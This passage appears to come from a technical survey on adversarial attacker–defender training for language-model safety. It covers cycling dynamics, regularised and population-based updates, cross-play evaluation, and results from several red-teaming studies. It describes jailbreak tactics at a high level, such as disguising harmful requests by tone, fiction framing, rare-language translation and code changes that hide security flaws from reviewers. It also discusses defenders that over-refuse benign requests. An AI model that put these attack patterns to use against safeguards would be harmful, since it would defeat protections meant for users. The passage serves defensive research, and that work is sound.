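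Adding players can mislead as well. A second copy of Zen in the table doesn't change the game, but it lowers the cyclic share from 71% to 57% and raises the policy version's lead over the value version from 6.7 to 20 points. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same split to preferences between language-model answers, proves that the split is unique, but only for a given population. A table with dozens of nearly identical checkpoints can therefore give almost any cyclic share, depending on which ones the developers saved.

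A sample can show that a game has cycles if the results are clear enough, but an evaluator can rule cycles out only with an argument from the rules of the game.

### Is the prompt-and-response game cyclic?

There is such an argument for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. The defender sees the prompt before it replies, so it could give every prompt x the reply with the highest possible score, M(x). If an attacker sends prompt x with probability p(x), this defender's expected score is the sum of p(x) × M(x) over all prompts. Any other defender scores at most M(x) on each prompt, so its expected score can't be higher, whatever the attacker does.

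The perfect defender is therefore a best response to every attacker and never has a reason to switch. An unlimited defender can also become perfect one prompt at a time, by fixing its reply to each prompt that beats it and keeping all its earlier fixes. The set of successful attacks then only shrinks, so the process doesn't cycle, though it may take a very long time, as in the game where each fix covered only nearby prompts.

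The three-attack game cycled because the defender had to choose its defence before seeing the attack. If it could recognise the attack first, it would use the matching defence every time, and attacks would succeed 5% of the time instead of 45%. An evaluator therefore has to ask what could stop a real defender from treating each prompt separately. There are at least four possibilities.

**Limited capacity.** A model may not be able to maintain all the defences at once. Suppose it can recognise only two of the three families of attack at a time. The third still succeeds 65% of the time, so the attacker switches to it and the cycle returns. The defender could reduce that rate to 25% by choosing at random which two families to defend against on each attempt, but a single trained network normally doesn't do this.

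The network may have enough capacity for every defence but **forget** the ones it isn't currently being trained on. In that case, a good defender exists, but training keeps moving away from it.

Fixing one attack can reopen another because training changes weights that many prompts share. If fixing attack 1 reopens attack 3, fixing attack 3 reopens attack 2, and fixing attack 2 reopens attack 1, then fixing them one at a time will never end. Training on all three together might still work.

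Suppose a defender can tell harmful requests from benign ones only by their tone, which is either clinical or chatty, and the attacker can write any request in either tone.

1. The defender refuses clinical requests and answers chatty ones.
2. The attacker makes harmful requests chatty and benign ones clinical, so the defender is wrong every time.
3. The defender learns to refuse chatty requests and answer clinical ones.
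4. The attacker swaps the tones, and the defender is wrong every time again.

Such a defender can at best guarantee that it is wrong only half the time, by ignoring tone and refusing at random. More capacity or a better memory wouldn't help unless the defender learned to recognise something other than tone. If the harmful and benign requests are word for word the same, the text contains nothing else to recognise.

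The argument for the perfect defender also covers only a single prompt and reply. In a longer conversation, the best answer to an early question can depend on what the user will ask next. An explanation of how a chemical reacts may be fine for a student but not for someone collecting the steps of a recipe. There may be no single policy that is best against both, so multi-turn conversations leave more room for cycles.

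The reassuring reading is that these limits matter little in practice, because large networks can hold many defences, most harmful requests are recognisable from their text, and a defender can practise against old attacks alongside new ones. If so, the game would be close to transitive for good defenders, and the remaining failures would mostly be attacks that training hasn't reached yet.

Under the worrying interpretation, attackers specialise in the prompts where the limits matter. They disguise harmful requests as benign ones and return to attacks the defender has stopped practising against. DACE reports that defenders forget earlier attacks, which gives this interpretation some support. Nobody has yet shown which interpretation is right for large models, but some fairly simple measurements would help to tell them apart.

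| Measurement | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Success of old attacks against newer defenders | Stays low | Rises once the attacker has moved on |
| Training one new defender on all saved attacks together | It blocks each about as well as a specialist | It blocks some only by letting others through |
| Effect of a single fix on other attacks and on benign requests | Little change, or better replies | Other attacks work again, or benign requests meet refusals |
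| Asking people or a stronger model to separate harmful from benign prompts by their text alone | They mostly can | They often can't |

If old attacks work again but a defender trained on all of them together can block them, the likely cause is forgetting or spillover, and training on old attacks again should help. If the jointly trained defender also fails, it may have too little capacity, or the requests may look too alike. If a larger model succeeds on the same data, the problem is probably capacity. If people and stronger models can't tell the requests apart either, further training against the same attacker is unlikely to help, because even the equilibrium defender would often be wrong.

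## Choose updates and opponents that damp the cycling

A developer can damp cycles by changing how each player updates or which opponents it trains against. Each remedy requires extra computation or changes which theoretical guarantees apply.

### Steps that look ahead

In the x × y game, plain gradient steps spiral outwards because each player responds to the other's current number, which changes at the same moment. An extragradient step corrects for this by computing the gradients twice. Both players first take a trial step:

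x_trial = x − ηy and y_trial = y + ηx.

They then go back to where they were and take the real step, using the trial values:

x_new = x − η × y_trial and y_new = y + η × x_trial.

Squaring and adding gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 − η² + η⁴) × (x² + y²).

The factor is below 1 for any step size between 0 and 1, so the players now spiral inwards.

Optimistic steps, which Daskalakis and Panageas analysed, have almost the same effect but need only one gradient per step. Each player assumes that the other will repeat its last update, so the first player responds to 2y − y_previous instead of y, and the second to 2x − x_previous instead of x.

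| Update (η = 0.1, starting distance 1) | Distance after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.6 | 145 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 0.006 |

These numbers assume exact gradients. If every gradient instead has a random error with standard deviation σ, the extragradient players stop approaching the equilibrium and hover at a typical distance of about 1.4σ from it. Smaller steps don't help, because each step's pull toward the equilibrium and the variance added by the noise both shrink with η². This weakness matters for language-model training, which estimates gradients from a limited sample of conversations.

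### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

A second kind of update charges each player for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe one such rule, magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and others had introduced in 2023. At each step, the new policy maximises

expected payoff − α × KL(new, reference) − (1/η) × KL(new, current).

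KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are the same. The last term limits the size of the step. The reference term damps the cycling. Without it, the rule is exactly multiplicative weights, which cycles or drifts to the boundary.

In the x × y game, we can penalize each player by α/2 times the squared distance between its number and its reference number. With α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, 100 plain gradient steps then reduce the distance from the new equilibrium to about 1% of its starting value, compared with 61% for extragradient without the penalty. Smaller steps also reduce the effect of noise, with the typical distance from equilibrium falling from about 0.48σ at η = 0.1 to 0.14σ at η = 0.01.

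But the penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the players still spiral outwards. They converge only if η is below about 0.02.

The bigger problem is that the players converge to the equilibrium of a different game, one that penalizes moving away from the reference. In the x × y game, if the reference is 1 unit from the true equilibrium, the new equilibrium is α/√(1 + α²) units from the true one, or 0.45 for α = 0.5.

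The same thing happens in the attack game with the general defence, where the best policy is to use that defence all the time and hold every attack to 20%. Let the reference be an equal mix of the four defences, and set α = 0.1, with success rates written as fractions. At the penalised optimum, the probability of each defence is proportional to

reference probability × exp(−success rate / α).

The attacker mixes its three attacks equally, so defences 1 to 3 each let through 45% and the general defence lets through 20%. The defender is therefore about 12 (e^2.5) times as likely to use the general defence as any one of the others. It uses the general defence 80% of the time and has a worst case of 24.9%. A smaller α would bring the worst case closer to 20% but would damp cycles less.

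### Moving the reference

The developer can remove the bias by moving the reference. The players train until they are close to the equilibrium of the penalised game, then that equilibrium becomes the new reference and they train again. In the x × y game with α = 0.5, the distance from the true equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09 over three stages. In the attack game, the worst case falls to 24.9%, 20.5% and 20.04%. The process stops only when the reference is the equilibrium of its own penalised game. The penalty is then zero and has no slope, so the reference is also an equilibrium of the original game.

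DeepMind used this approach, which it called regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), in DeepNash, its 2022 program for Stratego. Each stage requires a separate training run, and moving the reference too early undoes the damping. If the reference moves to the current policy after every step, the two KL terms merge and the rule becomes multiplicative weights again, with a smaller step size.

Some guarantees cover more realistic training. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that a policy gradient method converges in self-play to a regularised equilibrium. "Best-iterate" means that some policy during training gets close to that equilibrium, but it may not be the last one. To find it, a developer would have to measure exploitability at each checkpoint, which nobody can do exactly for a language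 model.

Self-RedTeam already uses a penalty of this kind, which discourages both roles from drifting from the original model. Because that reference model stays fixed, training targets the equilibrium of a changed game. In principle, this hardly affects the defender. With a = b = 1, refusing a harmful prompt scores 4 points more than answering it harmfully. Under a penalty of 0.01, that gap makes harmful answers less likely by a factor of e^400 at the optimum. The bias mostly affects the attacker, which avoids prompts that the original model would rarely write. A penalty this small may also do little to stop cycles.

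### Training against a pool of opponents

The other family of remedies keeps the ordinary update and replaces the latest opponent with a mixture of opponents. In fictitious self-play, which adapts fictitious play to machine learning, each player uses sample games to learn an approximate best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), from 2016, does this with two neural networks. One learns the best response and the other imitates the player's own average behaviour, so the developer doesn't have to store every past policy.

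The best response to a mixture of attacks can differ from the best response to any single attack. Training by turns never found the general defence, but that defence beats every specialised one as long as each attack makes up less than 75% of the mixture.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, also chooses how much weight each past opponent gets:

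1. Play every attacker in the pool against every defender in the pool, and record the results in a table.
2. Compute an equilibrium of this table, which gives a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add the new policies to the pools and repeat, until neither player can find a policy that improves on its mixture.

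Here is PSRO on the attack game with the general defence, starting from attack 1 and defence 1:

| Round | Attacks in pool | Defences in pool | Equilibrium of the table | Added to the pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Attack 1 against defence 1 (5%) | Attack 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | Attack 2 against defence 1 (65%) | Defence 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Each side mixes equally (35%) | Attack 3, general defence |
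| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, general | General defence all the time (20%) | No better attack exists |

PSRO finds the general defence in round 3, when the defender first trains against two attacks at once. If there were no general defence, PSRO would have to collect all three attacks and all three defences, and the defender's worst case would stay at 65% until PSRO added the last defence. Lanctot and colleagues note that the same method has to enumerate every move in rock-paper-scissors.

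They also show that several older methods differ only in the weights used in step 3. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives iterated best response, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. With equilibrium weights, some opponents get no weight, so the new policy may do badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

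Pools take a lot of compute because each round requires a full reinforcement learning run, which may have to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues shortened the wait by training a fixed number of rounds in parallel, but this meant using slightly outdated opponents. Convergence can also take many rounds. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play with exact best responses in a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Its exploitability was still 0.29 after 512 rounds, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A method that applies a no-regret rule at every decision point got below 0.001 in the same number of rounds.

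The stopping rule in step 4 also depends on training the new attacker well. If that attacker fails to beat the mixture, the mixture may be robust, or the attacker may be poorly trained.

AlphaStar's league adds exploiters, opponents with the narrower job of finding other agents' weaknesses. Its main agents train against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against those that beat them often. Main exploiters train only against the current main agents, while league exploiters look for weaknesses shared across the whole league. The developers periodically reset the exploiters to make them search for new weaknesses. An exploiter doesn't have to be robust itself, as Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2022) note in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, which makes its task easier than a main agent's. This approach requires a lot of training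 for agents that nobody will deploy.

### One member of a mixture

The convergence results for fictitious play and PSRO apply to mixtures of policies. To use a mixture as the theory assumes, a developer has to draw one policy at random at the start of each game and use it until the end. For a chatbot, that would mean drawing a defender for each conversation and not revealing which one.

Developers usually deploy a single policy instead, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. In the original three-attack game, the equal mixture of defences has a worst case of 45%, compared with 65% for each defence alone. The mixture does better because no attack works against all three defences.

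The gap can be much larger. If ten equally weighted defenders together let an attack through 5% of the time, nine of them may always stop it while the tenth lets it through half the time. With twenty defenders and the same 5% rate, one could fail every time. In general, a member with weight w can fail up to 1/w times as often as the mixture.

Training one network to imitate the mixture, as NFSP does, avoids storing the whole pool. But the guarantee then depends on how well the network imitates the mixture, including on prompts that were rare in training, so the developer would have to test the new network separately.

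### Which opponents stop the cycling

Hernandez and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in two games: rock-paper-scissors repeated ten times, with players who remember the last three rounds, and Connect Four, which is much more transitive. They saved 100 checkpoints per method in rock-paper-scissors and 60 in Connect Four, then played all of each run's checkpoints against each other.

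| Opponents in training | Repeated rock-paper-scissors | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | Beats its last version, but wins and losses alternate further back | Slow progress, with a 53% average win rate against earlier checkpoints |
| Later half of its history | Beats that half, loses to versions just before it | Also loses to versions just before that half |
| Whole history | Beats most earlier versions | Beats most earlier versions |
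| PSRO | Checkpoints after the 37th lose to the 20th to 26th | Generally improves over time |

The clearest warning for safety training comes from agents that trained only against a window of recent opponents. They forgot how to beat opponents soon after those opponents left the training pool, even in Connect Four. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that either Connect Four has some cycles after all or the neural networks introduce them. A safety game with few cycles of its own could have the same problem if developers train only on recent attacks. Training also cycled much like plain self-play under a fifth method, which chose opponents from the whole history but strongly favoured recent versions.

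A tidy table of checkpoints doesn't prove that the agents are strong, however. When Hernandez and colleagues played the methods against each other at rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play did better than both PSRO and training on the whole history, though the differences were small by the end. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that plain self-play cycled quickly through rock, paper and scissors, so its set of checkpoints soon included all three, which together are enough for an equilibrium. That helps the set of checkpoints but not the last checkpoint on its own. In Connect Four, PSRO did best, with an average lead of about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

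The results in the table come from one representative run per method, with 30 games for each pair of checkpoints, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 9 percentage points. PSRO was also very sensitive to the win rate a new policy needed over its last 30 games to join the pool. With a threshold of 80%, the pool grew to 118 policies in 55 minutes. At 85%, no new policy joined. At 70%, the pool reached 294 policies and the run took more than 36 hours.

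### Simple updates against specialised methods

Rudolph and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They wrote software that finds a best response in five games, which let them calculate exploitability exactly. The games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of situations a player could be in. For each of seven algorithms and each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five with ten new random seeds each. That came to 7,000 training runs.

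Four of the algorithms were specialised methods for such games: NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and the regret-based ESCHER. The other three were general policy gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO and PPG. Developers also use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train language models.

None of the specialised methods outperformed the three general ones, which were about equally good. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close to them or matched them. PSRO did badly. In the version of Hex where a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn, half of its 50 settings had an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and only about a tenth got below 0.75. Magnetic mirror descent had an exploitability of about 0.20 in that game and 0.14 in one of the tic-tac-toe games, so it was still some way from equilibrium.

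The strength of the regularisation mattered a great deal. All three general methods included a bonus for playing randomly, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from an equal mix of all moves. The best average results came with a bonus coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers who concluded that simple self-play fails may therefore have been using too little damping, as when the x × y players spiral outwards because α is too small.

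Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge the comparison's limits. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, four of the five games are similar, and all the algorithms seemed likely to improve with more than 10 million steps. They had also predicted that the general methods would do well, and they tuned the competitors themselves. Still, the results are good evidence that a developer should try a well-tuned, strongly regularised update before building a league. The results don't show that simple updates reach equilibrium in language-model training, where nobody can compute the exploitability.

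### Populations in safety training

*Red Teaming Game* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first paper to apply PSRO-style methods to attacks on language models. The attackers and defenders were versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and held conversations of up to three turns. A separate model scored how harmful the defender's replies were. In each round, PPO trained new policies against the current mixtures, with an extra reward for attacks that differed in meaning.

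Measured exploitability, here meaning NashConv, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds, so later mixtures were harder to improve on with the same training method. But NashConv should be calculated with the best possible opponent, and this measurement used the best one PPO could find, so the true value may be higher than 0.8. The algorithm also outputs a mixture of defenders, so even an exact value wouldn't apply to any single defender.

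*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge et al., 2026) trained populations for two tasks. In the first, an attacker edits real software and hides a security weakness in its changes, and a defender reviews them. The attacker scores only if the software still works and a real exploit succeeds when run. In the second, the attacker disguises harmful requests, and the defender, a guard model, tries to block them before they reach a chatbot.

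Each side has four policies, each a small set of added weights on the same base model. Each policy trains against all four opposing policies, which stay frozen during the update. Every 50 rounds, the weakest policy on each side in a tournament is replaced with a mutated or combined version of the survivors. Policies are ranked by their results and by how different they are from the others on their side.

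Pahwa and colleagues also changed how they assign credit. Two defenders review the same attack, and each learns from the difference between its score and the other's. This removes the effect of how hard the attack was, so the defender gets a clearer signal about its own choices. This method would help even in a game without cycles, so its contribution has to be separated from that of the population.

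They did this by giving all the co-trained versions the same number of attacks to generate and check. The table shows accuracy on four unseen applications, where guessing would give 50%. It also shows the success rate on WildGuardTest, a fixed set of prompts, about half of which are harmless.

| Defender | Code review accuracy | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only (not the same budget) | 59.3% | 9.2% |
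| One attacker and one defender | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| Four separately trained defenders, voting | 62.2% | 6.4% |
| Population, ordinary credit | 62.5% | 5.9% |
| Population, matched credit | 64.8% | 4.6% |

In code review, the population added only 1.1 points over a single pair, while matched credit added another 2.3. On jailbreaks, the population made the larger difference, cutting the success rate from 8.2% to 5.9%. But four defenders trained in separate pairs achieved most of that reduction by voting, so training against several opponents may not be necessary for much of the benefit. Voting does take four times as much compute to run.

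Keeping the population varied seems to help stability. Without the tournament's removals and its reward for variety, code review accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Five of 12 runs collapsed, for example into always using one strategy, compared with one of 12 with the full method.

### Old and outside opponents

Pahwa and colleagues didn't rely on training rewards to show progress, because a defender's reward also rises when its attacker stops improving. For the jailbreak task, they tested the final attacker against several frozen guards, including WildGuard, which wasn't used in training.

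| Guard | Success rate of the final attacker |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 27.8% |
| Population guard, 25% of the way through training | 38.2% |
| Population guard, halfway through | 31.5% |
| Guard trained against an attacker that never changed | 18.6% |
| Final population guard | 9.3% |

The attacker had succeeded against WildGuard only 12.4% of the time before this training, so it learned more from it than the quirks of its own opponents. Training against an adaptive attacker also helped the guard, since the final population guard let through half as many attacks as the guard trained against a fixed one.

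The final guard also resisted older attackers. Attackers from 25% and 50% of the way through training succeeded 5.1% and 6.4% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the final attacker. If the guard had lost its early defences, the older attackers should have done better. This is evidence against a simple cycle, but testing only two old checkpoints could easily miss a shorter cycle, and all the attackers came from the same training method.

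The code review results are less clear. The attacker evaded the current defender about 14% of the time throughout training, which could mean either steady progress on both sides or a cycle. Both players improved against frozen early opponents. When Pahwa and colleagues played saved attackers against saved defenders, a single strength rating for each policy explained much of the variation in success rates, but the remaining variation was six times what sampling noise would produce. That remainder is the cyclic part defined earlier, though they point out that it could also arise because success rates can't fall below zero.

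For deployment, they picked the defender with the highest Elo rating, which can't represent cycles. Their game isn't zero-sum, so the convergence results for mixtures wouldn't have covered the whole population either. But a random draw among the four defenders would be easy to try, because each policy adds only about 0.1% to the size of the base model and their software already runs all eight policies from one copy of it.

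## Play old attackers and defenders against each other

The success rate in a training log covers only the current attacker against the current defender. To find out whether a defender has lost its protection against older attacks, a developer can save checkpoints (copies of both models) throughout training and play every saved attacker against every saved defender. The results form a cross-play table. Of the useful tests of a robustness claim, this one takes the least compute because it needs no further training. With ten checkpoints per side and 320 harmful requests per pairing, it takes 32,000 attacks and as many replies.

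### How to read the table

Here is the table for the three-attack game, with one checkpoint of each player after every defender update:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 | Defender 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 5% | 65% | 65% | 5% | 65% | 65% |
| Attacker 2 | 65% | 5% | 65% | 65% | 5% | 65% |
| Attacker 3 | 65% | 65% | 5% | 65% | 65% | 5% |
| Attacker 4 | 5% | 65% | 65% | 5% | 65% | 65% |
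| Attacker 5 | 65% | 5% | 65% | 65% | 5% | 65% |
| Attacker 6 | 65% | 65% | 5% | 65% | 65% | 5% |

The diagonal contains the matched pairs, the only ones the training log recorded. The cycle appears as extra stripes of 5%, three checkpoints away from the diagonal. Every defender's column also contains a 65%, so no checkpoint is safer than the others.

The spacing of the checkpoints can hide a cycle. A team that saved only every third checkpoint would have attack 1 and defence 1 each time, so its table would show 5% in every cell. Saving often and at irregular intervals makes this unlikely.

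Several other kinds of training run can also produce a low diagonal. The next table shows one row and one column of the cross-play table for each. The cycling numbers come from the three-attack game, and the rest are invented.

| Pattern | First attacker against defenders 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Attackers 1, 2, 3 and 4 against the first defender |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% | 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% |
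| Forgetting | 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% | 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% |
| Cycling | 5%, 65%, 65%, 5% | 5%, 65%, 65%, 5% |
| Collapsed attacker | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 5%, 4%, 2%, 1% |

When both sides make steady progress, later defenders stop the first attacker more reliably, and later attackers beat the first defender more often. If the defender forgets, the first attacker starts to succeed again once the defender stops training against it. In cycling, the defender also forgets, but the attacker eventually returns to its old attack and the defender relearns the old defence. A collapsed attacker loses even to the first defender.

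Small differences between cells mean little. If the true rate is 2% everywhere and each cell is tested with 320 attacks, about one cell in a hundred will show 4% or more by chance. A team that finds a single bad cell should rerun it before attributing the result to forgetting.

A developer can fill in a row by replaying the attacker's saved prompts or by having the saved attacker write new ones. New prompts are a better test if the defender has trained on the old ones, because it may have learned only to recognise those exact prompts. The table also needs a row of harmless requests, since a defender that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

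### A number for forgetting

*DACE*, the method that builds on MAGIC's game, defines a forgetting statistic. Take the attacks that the attacker produced at some step t₀ and that succeeded against the defender of that time. For a later step t, the statistic is

F(t₀, t) = average of (success rate against the defender at t − success rate against the defender at t₀).

A positive value means that the current defender is more vulnerable to these attacks than the old defender was.

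In the three-attack game, let t₀ be the moment just after the defender has learned defence 1. Attack 1 then succeeds 5% of the time. After its next update, the defender has switched to defence 2, and attack 1 succeeds 65% of the time. The statistic is 65 − 5 = 60 percentage points.

However, the choice of t₀ can hide forgetting. Suppose t₀ is when the attacker has just switched to attack 2 and the defender still uses defence 1, so the attack succeeds 65% of the time. Once the defender learns defence 2, F is 5 − 65 = −60 points. When the defender moves on to defence 3, F rises to 65 − 65 = 0. The defender has lost everything it learned about attack 2, but F isn't positive because the rate at t₀ was measured before the defender had learned anything about that attack. It is safer to subtract the attack's lowest success rate against any defender since t₀. That rate is 5% here, so the forgetting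 is again 60 points.

This affects how to read DACE's own evidence. In a version of the method without its remedy for forgetting, attacks saved around step 100 succeeded 24.5% of the time against the final defender, at step 300. But the developers saved only attacks that succeeded, so the original success rate may well have been higher than 24.5%. If so, F would be negative, and the run wouldn't count as forgetting under the paper's definition. Comparing this version of the method with others is more informative.

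### DACE's remedies for collapse and forgetting

*DACE* calls the attacker's failure "attack strategy collapse" and the defender's failure "defence adversarial forgetting". Each can make the other worse, because an attacker that keeps using the same few attacks trains a narrow defender, which then pushes the attacker back towards those attacks.

To counter collapse, DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 styles, such as slang or role play, which gives 120 cells. An archive stores the successful attacks. The attacker earns a coverage reward for making the archive more even, measured by its entropy, which is highest when all cells contain equally many attacks. The reward is

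(entropy gained from this attack) / (largest gain possible from any single attack),

or zero if the attack makes the archive less even.

Suppose there are only three cells, and the archive holds eight role-play attacks, two slang attacks and no misspelled attacks. Another role-play attack earns 0, a slang attack earns 0.33 and a misspelled attack earns 1. Attacks that fail earn half as much, so the attacker still has a reason to try neglected styles. The attacker states which cell it is aiming for, which gives it an incentive to misstate it, but an independent classifier agreed with the stated cell 94% to 96% of the time.

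DACE's remedy for forgetting is a replay pool. Each batch of defender training contains 64 new attacks and 32 old ones. For every old attack, the pool keeps a count of successes (s), starting with the one that got the attack into the pool, and of failures (f). It estimates the attack's success rate as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

The counts shrink by 10% each round, so old evidence about a changing defender matters less. To choose the 32 attacks, DACE draws a random plausible success rate for each candidate, given its counts, and picks those with the highest rates. This favours attacks known to be dangerous, but sometimes picks those with little recent evidence.

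The pool deletes an attack when its estimated success rate falls below 45% after enough trials. That saves space, but nobody will notice if the attack starts working again. A developer who wants to measure forgetting should therefore keep a separate archive and delete nothing from it.

The paper trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with one remedy missing, one run each:

| Version | Grid cells with a successful attack | Success of step-100 attacks against the final defender | Success of step-300 attacks |
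|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| No coverage reward | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| No replay pool | 99.1% | 24.5% | 12.8% |

Each remedy mainly helped with the problem it was designed for. Without the replay pool, the oldest attacks worked about twice as well as the newest, as we would expect from forgetting. This difference didn't appear when the pool was used. Full DACE may have trained on some of these prompts, though, so its 7.3% could partly reflect memorization of particular texts. But it also did better outside the archive, where WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts succeeded 6.8% of the time against full DACE, compared with 16.0% without the pool and 15.0% without the coverage reward.

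*DACE* also reports a cross-play table on HarmBench requests. Matched pairs had attack success rates between 1.56% and 3.44%, and no earlier attacker exceeded 1.88% against a later defender. Later attackers and later defenders both did better against every fixed opponent, which is the pattern of steady progress.

The percentages correspond to 5, 11 and 6 successes in 320 attempts, so differences between neighbouring cells could easily be noise. The consistent direction across the table is better evidence than any one cell.

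### A low matched rate can mean a weak attacker

DACE also tested its attackers and MAGIC's on four models that neither had trained against: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

| Attacker | Average on the four unseen models | Against MAGIC's defender | Against DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
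| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

Between steps 150 and 300, the success rate of MAGIC's attacker against MAGIC's defender fell from 7.7% to 3.8%. At least part of that drop must have come from the attacker getting weaker, though in a training log it would look as if the defender was improving. The attacker's average success rate on unseen models fell from 43.9% to 14.3% over the same period, well below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. On Mistral 7B alone, it fell from 58.3% to 11.5%.

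DACE's final attacker had a similarly low matched rate of 5.3%, but it succeeded against MAGIC's defender 16.3% of the time, more than four times as often as MAGIC's own attacker did. From the matched rates alone, MAGIC's defender would have looked slightly better than DACE's. Against the untrained attacker, the two defenders performed about equally well.

The comparison comes from a competing team and uses a single training run for each attacker, so it doesn't establish that MAGIC's attacker always collapses. One possible cause of the collapse is that a successful defender leaves the attacker little to learn from. These methods score each attack relative to other attacks on the same request, so when every attack on a request fails, the scores don't show which was best.

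The cross-play table should also include a few fixed models that took no part in training, which takes little extra work. If later attackers do worse against these models than earlier attackers did, the attacker has collapsed, and a falling matched rate is weak evidence that the defender has improved.

### Attackers that get stronger but less varied

An attacker can also become less diverse while its success rate rises. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker against Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model in three separate runs. Diversity was measured as the distance between the embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) of attacks on the same request.

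After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, diversity had fallen to 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's. Over the same period, the first attack went from succeeding against the original defender on at most 4% of requests to succeeding on 58% to 85%. The attacks had also become longer, and longer attacks tend to look more alike in the embedding. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the original diversity remained.

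The attackers increasingly relied on hypothetical framing, such as presenting a request as fiction or a thought experiment. This framing accounted for 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

This experiment used a frozen defender only to score attacks, so it couldn't show whether competition with a changing defender caused the drop in attack diversity. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) added a run in which the attacker trained against a frozen defender throughout.

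| Training run | Diversity after 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender also trains | 89% | 55% |
| Frozen defender | 50% | 52% |
| Defender also trains, attacker learns at half the rate | 100% | 71% |

The attacker's range of attacks narrowed just as much, and sooner, against a defender that never changed. The narrowing therefore doesn't require the defender to learn too. It probably comes from rewarding only success. In all three runs, attacks that resembled a previous winner succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than other attacks, so an attacker rewarded only for success will drift towards them.

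Each condition had only one run, and chance clearly affected the results. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, but their diversity already differed before it. The difference after 12 updates may therefore overstate how much a changing defender delays the narrowing.

Cross-play success rates can't reveal this kind of collapse. An attacker with one very effective trick looks strong against every defender that hasn't learned to stop it, and the defender then practices against only that trick. Developers therefore also need to count the kinds of attack. On DACE's grid, MAGIC's attacks in the last 15 steps of training covered 46% of the cells, compared with 88% for DACE's.

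### Progress over several rounds

Some studies report part of a cross-play table. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B defender for three rounds and tested it in each round with five outside attack methods: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation into rare languages. It scored harm from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing, specific harmful answer.

| Round | Harm score of outside attacks | Success rate of CHASE's attacker | Harm score of CHASE's attacker |
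|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.272 | 51% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 0.22 |

The defender kept improving against outside attacks, but by less each time. Markasserithodi and colleagues call this "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". A weakening attacker would produce the same pattern, because the defender would have less to learn from each new set of attacks. CHASE's attacker did get past the defender more often, but the answers it obtained were much less harmful. The team could have separated the two explanations by playing the first attacker against the third defender and the third attacker against the original model, but they don't report either result.

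The average also hides one attack that became more effective. The original model refused 92% of translated JailbreakBench requests, but the defender refused only 77% after round 1 and 79% after round 3. On a different set of translated requests, refusals increased. If CHASE's attackers never wrote in those languages, a cross-play table of its checkpoints would not have shown the drop on JailbreakBench.

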